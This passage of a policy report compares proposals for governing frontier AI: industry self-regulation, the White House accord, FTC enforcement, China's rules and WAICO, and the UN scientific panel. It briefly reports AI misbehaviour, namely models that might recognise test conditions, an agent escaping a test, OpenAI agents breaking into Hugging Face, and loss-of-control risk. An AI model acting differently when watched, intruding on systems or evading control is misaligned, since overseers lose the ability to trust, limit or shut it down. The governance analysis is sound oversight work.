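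The third problem, legitimacy, is partly a matter of foreign policy. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to accept standards from a body that American companies pay for. The public may not trust it either if it tests for weapons and hacking but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. But adding those subjects would overstretch a small technical staff, and other agencies already deal with some of them.

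Access and talent have to be addressed together because testers need both. Companies now decide for each release what an evaluator may see, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and they employ most of the people who can test frontier models properly. Hassabis's compulsory stage would guarantee access to models awaiting release, but not to training records or internal models.

Measurement is the hardest problem to solve through legislation. Models soon score near the maximum on a benchmark, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certified system may change within a month. A developer could pass a test with a chatbot and then connect the same model to a web browser and a company's payment system. The standards body would need rules on which changes require a new test. Even then, it would be certifying behavior under test conditions that a capable model might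 recognize.

### A warning from the credit-rating agencies

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2006 an investment bank could buy several thousand home loans, pool them and sell securities backed by the repayments. Many investors would buy, or were allowed to buy, such a security only if an agency such as Moody's rated it highly. The bank chose and paid the agency. It could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous, so a strict agency risked losing the fee.

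The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created after the crash, found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of the mortgage securities given a top rating that year eventually lost it. The rating agencies survived partly because financial regulations still relied on their ratings, so banks still needed the ratings however bad they had been. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to issuers, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers generally still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

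The comparison fits some AI proposals better than others. A single standards body with compulsory membership wouldn't lose a customer by failing a model, because the developer couldn't go elsewhere. Industry pressure would instead come through the body's board and budget. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026) reports that FINRA, which some members of Congress attacked at hearings in March 2026, has been trying to improve its relations with brokers and announced a $100 million rebate to its members. The rebate shows that the industry's goodwill matters to FINRA, though it doesn't prove that FINRA has become lenient.

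The White House accord resembles the credit-rating system more closely, because each company picks its own auditor. An auditor with three clients that each pay $20 million a year would lose a third of its income if one left over criticism. The accord lacks the legal backing that credit ratings had, since no law yet makes an auditor's approval a condition of selling a model. If Congress added that condition and let developers keep choosing their auditors, it would recreate most of what went wrong with the ratings.

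Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate three functions, in both structure and funding: writing specifications, providing shared testing infrastructure, and evaluating AI systems. Only money from outside the industry would fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for the testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium, and every evaluator could use it.

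This is a good division because developers do less damage by funding testing software, which outside engineers can inspect, than by paying the people who decide on a passing score. But evaluation needs the most expensive staff. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. A hundred would cost $100 million, the full annual amount that June's House draft proposed for CAISI. His levy on compute providers could raise the money without letting any one developer threaten to withhold it, though the providers would pass the cost on to their customers.

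### Should an industry regulate itself?

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, former Treasury official Graham Steele accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He fears a system that locks in the advantages of a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) criticizes AI companies for raising the alarm about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

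The history of American brokers supports Steele. According to *Between Contract and Command*, an article in the Wayne Law Review, reputable brokers had good reason to police one another because cheats drove investors away. But the larger firms also used self-policing to raise costs for smaller rivals, and the crash of 1929 exposed its limits.

Federal supervision didn't solve the problem at once. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve, review and change the rules of self-regulatory bodies, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes to gaps in those bodies' performance. FINRA's predecessor still failed to stop Nasdaq dealers in the 1990s from keeping the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. Two economists pointed this out in 1994, and the SEC censured the organization two years later. Hassabis wants to copy the FINRA that emerged after Congress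 and the SEC had spent decades taking power away from the industry, but the voluntary first stage of his plan looks more like the system they had to repair.

Supporters of self-regulation reply that government is too slow and pays too little. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) contrasts the pace of frontier AI with that of conventional federal rulemaking. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process would bring this influence into the open. Thomas also thinks developers would want the body to scrutinize their rivals, since any given rule burdens some of them less than others.

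The argument about pay is convincing, because Congress is unlikely to offer civil servants $1 million a year. The argument about speed is less convincing. An AI body's rules would still need a public agency's approval, and the SEC's 240-day limit for such approvals is longer than the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act would give its new office to write rules. A private body might save time mainly in updating the tests, if its supervisor let it do so without approving each change.

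Thomas makes a newer argument, based on the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but couldn't dismiss the board of a private nonprofit. This would give some protection to an evaluator that reports unwelcome findings, though its rules and budget would still need approval from officials the president can remove.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that Congress should instead create a new expert agency to enforce safety testing alongside rules on competition and personal data. Thomas concedes that a public regulator could in theory have all the advantages of a private one, but says Congress has never combined them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has some of them, since it is funded by fees from banks and sets its own pay scale,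 but its salaries are far below $1 million.

Thomas's design also accommodates much of Steele's argument, because his supervising agency could write a rule itself if the private body failed to, and could punish developers directly. An industry body is easier to defend as a well-paid testing service for a public regulator. The industry already cooperates voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum. Every major developer except xAI belonged to it when Lawfare described it, but it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

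### The accord of 29 September

The administration has so far chosen something much lighter than FINRA. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company agreed to:

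- run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and oversee the repairs

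Unlike Hassabis's tests, the accord covers training as well as release. But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, not whether the model is safe enough, so a company with modest controls could pass if they worked. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and the commitments include no duty to show them to the government or the public.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. The accord allows for Congress to turn the steps into law later.

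The voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in July 2023 give some idea of how long such pledges last. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The companies had made progress on security testing but less on public reporting about what their systems could do. Both testing and reporting depended on the companies' goodwill, but outsiders can notice a missing report more easily than a weak test, so the weaker record on reporting is discouraging.

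Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to oversee the government's response, CBS News reported. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and so once supervised FINRA. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

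The force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, is to build a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents to the government. The force told companies it would not tolerate late incident reports, but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

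On 3 December the force's officials met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to wait a month for standards to judge the controls by, and the audited companies will have a large part in writing those standards.

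### How the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. A Cato Institute essay supports the accord partly because this power might give the accord some force. The FTC would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them.

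Suppose a developer announces on 31 December that it monitors all its agents during training, and a leaked memo later shows that it switched the monitoring off for three months to save compute. The FTC could demand internal documents, file a complaint and negotiate an order requiring the company to keep its promise. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but a developer that broke the order would risk civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order that had settled FTC charges over its privacy promises.

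The FTC would find some of the accord's promises much easier to enforce than others. It could readily establish whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but it would struggle to prove that controls were not "robust", since neither the accord nor any agency has defined the word. A company might also escape future liability by announcing that it no longer followed the accord, and the FTC would have no promise to enforce against a new developer that never signed.

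The Cato Institute's concern is that the accord sets no limits on what the government may do. Companies don't know whether a good audit would protect them from prosecution, or whether officials might use export controls again. The Justice Department may resolve some of this uncertainty, since the National Law Review reports that the department's own task force on superintelligence, announced in November, will develop guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. But the president can now remove the FTC's commissioners, so companies may reasonably expect enforcement to depend on their relations with the White House.

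Congress could give the FTC a firmer role by law. It has already done so in horse racing, where a private authority brings charges, an arbitrator reviews them and the FTC's commissioners have the final say, as Washington (2025) explains in *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication*. Thomas thinks the FTC has too much political baggage to supervise AI, but the horse racing arrangement shows that the SEC is not the only option.

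### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for a long period, with access to its systems and permission to question its staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants in a similar role. It limits inspectors' time at any one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

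Embedded evaluators would see much that pre-release tests miss. They could examine models a company never intends to sell and watch how it uses them to speed up research. They could also notice that engineers had relaxed a safeguard to meet a deadline, or find an incident the company had overlooked. In the example of the switched-off monitoring, the FTC wouldn't have to wait for a leak to learn what had happened.

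METR's review of Anthropic came close to this arrangement, but it was temporary, and Anthropic could redact the results. Permanent teams at every frontier developer would draw on the same small pool of experts as California's IVOs and the proposed federal verifiers.

The accord leaves each company and its auditor to agree on the terms of access. The contracts due by 31 December could let auditors see internal models, require a company to give reasons for dismissing its auditor, and allow an auditor to report an urgent danger to the government without the company's consent. Without the right to report, an auditor who found such a danger could do little more than tell the company's board.

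## China's regulators and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In China, a company may not open a chatbot to the public until regulators have examined it, and regulators can later suspend the service without going to court. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires this kind of approval. But the Chinese system grew out of internet censorship, and its tests mostly concern the content of a chatbot's answers, not whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control.

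Internationally, China has sponsored the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai with 38 founding members. China was still setting it up in November 2026, and it has no authority over developers.

### Who writes the rules

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It is a government agency and also the office of a Communist Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The CAC therefore has no independence from the country's leadership, but it is more independent of AI companies than most Western regulators are, because the state funds it and developers cannot lobby a legislature to cut its powers.

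Several ministries share the work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and licenses telecom services, the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research ethics, and the Ministry of Public Security runs the police. They often issue rules jointly with the CAC, so the agencies that want AI to grow have to reach agreement with those that want to control it. Seven agencies signed the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. The CAC's April draft had required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer could have guaranteed. The final text required only effective measures to make it more accurate.

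The rules are broad. For example, they require developers to uphold "core socialist values" without specifying how to measure that. A national standards committee on cybersecurity, known as TC260, turns such phrases into tests. Its members include government institutes and technology companies, so Chinese developers help write the standards they have to meet, much as American developers would under the White House accord. In China, however, the CAC decides whether a company has met them.

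### One chatbot, from testing to inspection

A company in China that wants to offer a language model it has trained to the public as a chatbot needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), because the chatbot could influence public opinion.

The company starts by testing its own training data and model against TC260's requirements, which the committee published in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. The company must check a sample of 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It then asks the model 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5%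 of those on a legitimate list. The 5% limit discourages developers from making a chatbot that simply refuses to discuss politics or history.

The company sends the results, its question bank and its list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there question the model themselves and pass the file to the national office. Either office can send it back for changes. Formally this is only a filing, but it works as a license because the company can't launch without it. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after the new rules had taken effect and regulators had cleared it. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model needs only a simpler local registration.

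After the launch, the Hangzhou company has to label AI-generated content, handle complaints and report illegal material. If an inspector asks, it must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, and give technical help. Officials can summon the managers for a talk, order corrections within a deadline or, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. The CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a three-month campaign against misuse of AI in 2025.

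Other laws carry larger penalties. In the best-known case, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app in July 2021, four days after Didi listed its shares in New York. A year later, the CAC fined Didi 8.03 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for breaking data and cybersecurity laws. A company can in principle challenge such decisions in court, but the courts also answer to the Party, and large technology companies rarely try.

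The most important gap in the Interim Measures is their scope. They exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If the Hangzhou company kept a more powerful model for its own researchers, it wouldn't need to file that model. The measures also don't clearly cover developers that publish their models' weights for download, as many Chinese companies do. If the company published its weights, the CAC could suspend its chatbot but couldn't recall copies of the model from abroad.

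### Rules for human-like services

The newest major rules cover AI services, such as virtual companions, that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

The draft addressed several dangers in unusual detail. A provider would have to remind people they were talking to a machine and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Children would need a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship. A service would need a security assessment once it had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

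Nearly all of these rules protect users, and many might have come from a Western consumer agency. But the draft also banned content that endangers national security or spreads rumors. Companion apps that talk to millions of lonely people could shape their opinions, which helps explain why China's internet censor regulates these apps.

### Can China act faster than Western legislatures?

The CAC can make binding rules without a legislative vote. It publishes a draft, usually takes comments for about a month, and issues the final version once the other agencies agree. The table shows the time from the first published draft or the introduction of a bill until the law took effect.

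| Rules | First published | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| China: human-like services | December 2025 | July 2026 | 6½ |
| California: companion chatbots (SB 243) | January 2025 | January 2026 | 11 |
| California: frontier models (SB 53) | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| EU: AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 |

China wrote its rules much faster than the European Union did, though the AI Act covers far more than either Chinese measure. California took longer than China to write its law on companion chatbots but started earlier, so its rules on suicidal users took effect more than six months before China's. An authoritarian government can write a rule quickly once it has decided to, but it may not make that decision any sooner than a democratic one.

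China has also been slow to pass a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan replaced this with a vaguer promise to work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Xi said in July 2026 that China would improve its laws, regulations, policy frameworks, application standards and ethical guidelines, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This mixture suits the leadership because officials can change a standard or a set of interim measures more easily than a statute, and a comprehensive law might burden the companies it hopes will catch up with American rivals.

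China does have a clear advantage in enforcement. The European Commission may need years to fine a developer, while the CAC had Didi removed from app stores within days. But without independent review, nobody outside the government can test whether the evidence justified an order, and a company that fears sudden punishment has a reason to hide its problems. The United States can also act quickly. In June 2026, the Trump administration took two of Anthropic's models away from the public without a new law.

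### Catastrophic risk

Chinese officials take extreme risks from AI seriously, at least in speeches and official documents. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi, in the same July speech, called for greater awareness of risks and for keeping AI under human control. In its 2024 document, TC260 told developers to watch for models that can deceive humans, copy or modify themselves, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. The committee's revised AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 gave more attention to loss of control.

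These passages are nonbinding advice. A chatbot must be tested for 31 risks before release, but those tests don't measure how well it could help someone design a virus or break into a network. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that cover testing for severe risks. China's binding rules therefore require less of developers on catastrophic risk than the EU's do.

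Two other sets of rules come closer to covering what happens inside AI developers. Ethics rules from 2023 require outside experts to review certain research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems for situations that put safety or health at risk, after the institution's own ethics committee has reviewed it. These rules cover development before release but don't mention frontier models. Since November 2025, operators of computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure, compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. But this duty to report falls on the operator whose network suffers the damage, so it doesn't clearly require a developer to report that its agent escaped from a test.

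Regulators could extend the existing system to cover catastrophic risk fairly easily. TC260 could add tests of dangerous capabilities to its standard, and the CAC could refuse to file a model that failed them. Neither step would require a vote in the legislature. Covering models used only inside a company would require a bigger change, because the Interim Measures themselves exempt them.

### From an initiative to an organization

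China's proposals for international AI rules began with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) lists the plan's stated principles as benefiting people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

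A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

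The first signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Kenya, and nine more countries had signed by mid-August. None of the signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union. In November China's ambassador to Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The United States seems unlikely to accept, because it is building its own alliance, Pax Silica, to keep AI and chip supply chains secure from China.

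### Votes, money and functions

In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, written for the newspaper Kommersant, Anna Sytnik (2026) summarizes the agreement's text. Sytnik is a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, the group of large emerging economies. She writes that any state may join and each has one vote in the council. The council tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if it doesn't. If all 38 founders joined and voted, 26 votes would carry a proposal and 13 could block it, so China could neither impose a decision nor veto one by itself.

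The only other permanent body is a secretariat, which will prepare the decisions the council votes on. This preparation may matter more than the votes. The council must take account of different regions when it chooses a chair or fills the secretariat, but the agreement doesn't require the posts to rotate among regions. The agreement also doesn't create a permanent panel of independent scientists. Members are to settle disputes by consultation, without binding arbitration.

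The organization gets its money from annual dues, joint projects and, if the council approves, voluntary gifts from governments, companies and individuals. Sytnik finds no limit on one donor's share, no compulsory public register of gifts and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. If the dues raised $10 million a year and the Chinese government gave another $40 million, China would supply most of the budget while still having one vote out of 38. The staff would know that China was funding their programs.

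WAICO's functions are modest. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists making technical standards more consistent, helping systems work together and encouraging open-source development. WAICO is also meant to train specialists, run joint projects and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, all for civilian uses only. The agreement, as Interfax describes it, doesn't give WAICO the power to inspect a laboratory or halt a model, so a developer that ignored the organization would face no penalty from it.

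### Is it operating?

In early November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement. Xinhua reported that on 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still spoke of preparing the organization and said China would push to get it running. The accounting news site Klerk reports in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government decree accepting the agreement, so the site may have confused the two.

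Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" in Beijing, where Iranian officials proposed an AI ethics department and condemned the military use of AI, a subject outside WAICO's remit. The meeting suggests that members have begun to work together, but it doesn't show that the council has started making formal decisions or that the secretariat has a staff and a budget. In early December, WAICO is best described as an organization that has a founding treaty and members but is still being built.

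### Where WAICO fits among existing institutions

Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared WAICO with 14 other international or regional arrangements in June 2026, a month before the signing. They asked how each one admits members, how complete its organization is and what it emphasizes. For the last question, they scored its founding documents from 0 to 1 on several principles and combined five of the scores:

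orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A body that emphasizes only rights and safety scores −2, and one that emphasizes only the other three scores +3. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the UN's new AI bodies 0 and WAICO +2. A second scale ran from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every country. The researchers found that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combined universal membership with a clear emphasis on sovereignty and development. The Western groups mostly admit countries that share certain values. The African Union's strategy and the BRICS statement have priorities similar to WAICO's, but both organizations limit their membership.

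The finding about membership is more reliable than the one about values. The formula subtracts safety from development, as if the two were opposed. A body that gave full weight to all five principles would score 1, close to the score of 0 for a body that gave them no weight. The scores also depend on the judgment of the researchers, who acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether other people would score the documents the same way.

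They gave WAICO one point out of five for its organization, the joint lowest score. That score is out of date because the July agreement gives WAICO a charter, voting rules and a defined membership, and provides for a secretariat. On paper, WAICO would now score about four.

Early evidence supports the study's three predictions. As predicted, most members are developing countries outside the Western-led groups, and the agreement sets no political test for joining. The study also predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. At least three of WAICO's 38 founders (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to that partnership.

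### A forum for developing countries, or a channel for Chinese standards?

The first reading is that WAICO serves countries that other institutions have neglected. None of the eight Western-led arrangements in the study makes closing the gap in AI capacity a central goal. The UN gives these countries a place to discuss principles, but Sytnik points out that it doesn't provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. China has offered 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Guey and colleagues lean toward this view and expect WAICO to work mainly as a "caucus with an address", in which developing countries agree on positions to take to larger forums.

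On the second reading, China is using the organization to spread its own technical standards. China already proposes standards in international committees, signs agreements on mutual recognition and writes its requirements into contracts and aid programs abroad. WAICO would add 37 governments to that effort. If a health ministry in Zambia, for example, accepted a Chinese-trained team, a Chinese model and a testing method based on TC260's, it would have to retrain staff and repeat tests to switch later to an American or European supplier, even if it had never promised to stay with China.

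Both readings can be right, since a country can gain useful technology and also become dependent on its supplier. The study's predictions can't distinguish between them, because China would want many developing countries as members either way. The reluctance of some large countries is more informative. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO gave its members real influence over decisions.

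Better evidence will come from WAICO's first few years of work:

- The budget: published accounts in which China pays a moderate share would support the first reading, and large Chinese gifts tied to particular projects the second.
- The standards: if the council substantially changes or rejects a Chinese draft, the other members have real influence. If it adopts Chinese texts almost word for word, equal votes mean little.
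- The projects: a body that serves its members would let them choose among Chinese, Western and local models, and would help them run open models on their own computers.
- The secretariat: officials from several regions in charge of standards and finance would be a better sign than a foreign figurehead with Chinese deputies.

American policy could make this evidence harder to interpret. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. If the United States acts on that warning, some WAICO members may rely on Chinese technology because they have no other supplier, regardless of what WAICO's founders intended.

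## The United Nations panel and dialogue, and the network of national institutes

The United Nations has 193 member states, compared with the 38 that founded China's new organization. In August 2025, its members agreed without a vote to create two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting. Neither can make binding rules or give orders to developers. Outside the UN, nine countries and the EU run a network of institutes that test models, and the Council of Europe has drawn up a treaty on AI and human rights.

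### Forty scientists and a two-day meeting

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. After an open call, the secretary-general recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members.

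The Assembly approved the first list, drawn from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, as do two Chinese scientists. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members can work for AI companies, and one, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Such members know how developers work, but they also help assess their own employers' products.

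The panel's job is to summarize existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs on particular subjects. It can't demand documents from companies or tell governments which laws to pass. Neither UN body may deal with military AI, but that boundary is hard to maintain in practice. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Dialogue that the same models and chips had already reached the battlefield, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026).

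The Assembly gave the two bodies no new money. It told the secretary-general to support them from existing resources and invited donations from governments, foundations and companies. In its first report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organization. Donations must be made public, a safeguard that Sytnik didn't find in the agreement establishing China's organization. But a panel that depends on donations can lose its staff if a few donors stop giving.

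### What they produced in 2026

The panel met for the first time in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they regulate, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

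The panel's second publication, released on 21 September, was a more specific brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out about two months earlier. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives three conditions under which humans could lose control of an AI system: the system has a goal its developers didn't intend, it can pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. Bengio said that all three had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict that a severe loss of control would happen, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

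The brief also defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. The FRONTIER Act would make American developers report a loss of control but does not define the term, so Congress could borrow the panel's wording. This is probably the most practical use for the panel's work so far.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. By either count, far more governments took part than in any of the earlier AI forums run by rich countries.

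They had different priorities. Organizers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The three international lawyers writing in EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law in their statements, but that the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The lawyers also found few suggestions about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace. They think the Dialogue is most likely to produce commitments on access to AI.

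The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary instead of negotiating a declaration. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw emerging agreement in four areas: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of these covers when a frontier developer should stop training a model. The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027.

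### How a scientific panel can lead to binding rules

Supporters look to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, as the precedent. Like the AI panel, it assesses published research and cannot make rules. It influences treaties through a three-stage process.

The first is assessment, in which scientists review the published research on climate change and state how confident they are in each finding. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts.

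Next, government delegates meet the authors and approve the "Summary for Policymakers" line by line. A delegation can ask for different wording, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence. The process is slow, and critics say it produces cautious language, but a government that has accepted a sentence about rising temperatures can't easily dispute it later in treaty talks.

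The last stage is negotiation, which diplomats conduct separately. The IPCC finished its first assessment in August 1990, and the General Assembly opened treaty talks that December. The table shows what followed and when the AI panel would reach the same points if its July 2026 report had the same effect.

| Step | Climate | AI at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | August 1990 | July 2026 |
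| Framework convention adopted | May 1992 | April 2028 |
| Framework convention in force | March 1994 | February 2030 |
| Kyoto Protocol adopted, with binding emission targets | December 1997 | November 2033 |
| Kyoto Protocol in force | February 2005 | January 2041 |

The 1992 convention set no binding emission targets, so no country faced one until more than 14 years after the IPCC's first assessment. By then the United States had declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada later withdrew. The IPCC gave governments an agreed set of facts, but it couldn't make them willing to pay for emission cuts.

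### Where the comparison fails

A few companies own much of the best evidence about frontier AI, whereas climate scientists in any country can measure the atmosphere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them. The panel can synthesize only what others have published, so when Anthropic redacted more than half of METR's most informative evidence, the panel and everyone else lost access to the redacted material.

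Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence about climate. The panel cites doubling times of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At that rate, task length would have grown 70-fold to 1,700-fold in the 43 months between the first climate assessment and the start of the first climate treaty. An IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years, whereas the AI panel wrote its report in about three months. Thematic briefs help the panel keep up, but a text written that quickly can't go through several rounds of outside review.

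Governments also have less of a stake in the AI panel's conclusions, because they don't approve its text. This prevents a government from removing a sentence it finds awkward, but it also leaves every government free to ignore the report. The panel leans towards scientific credibility over political legitimacy. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies of this kind lose authority unless they balance the two.

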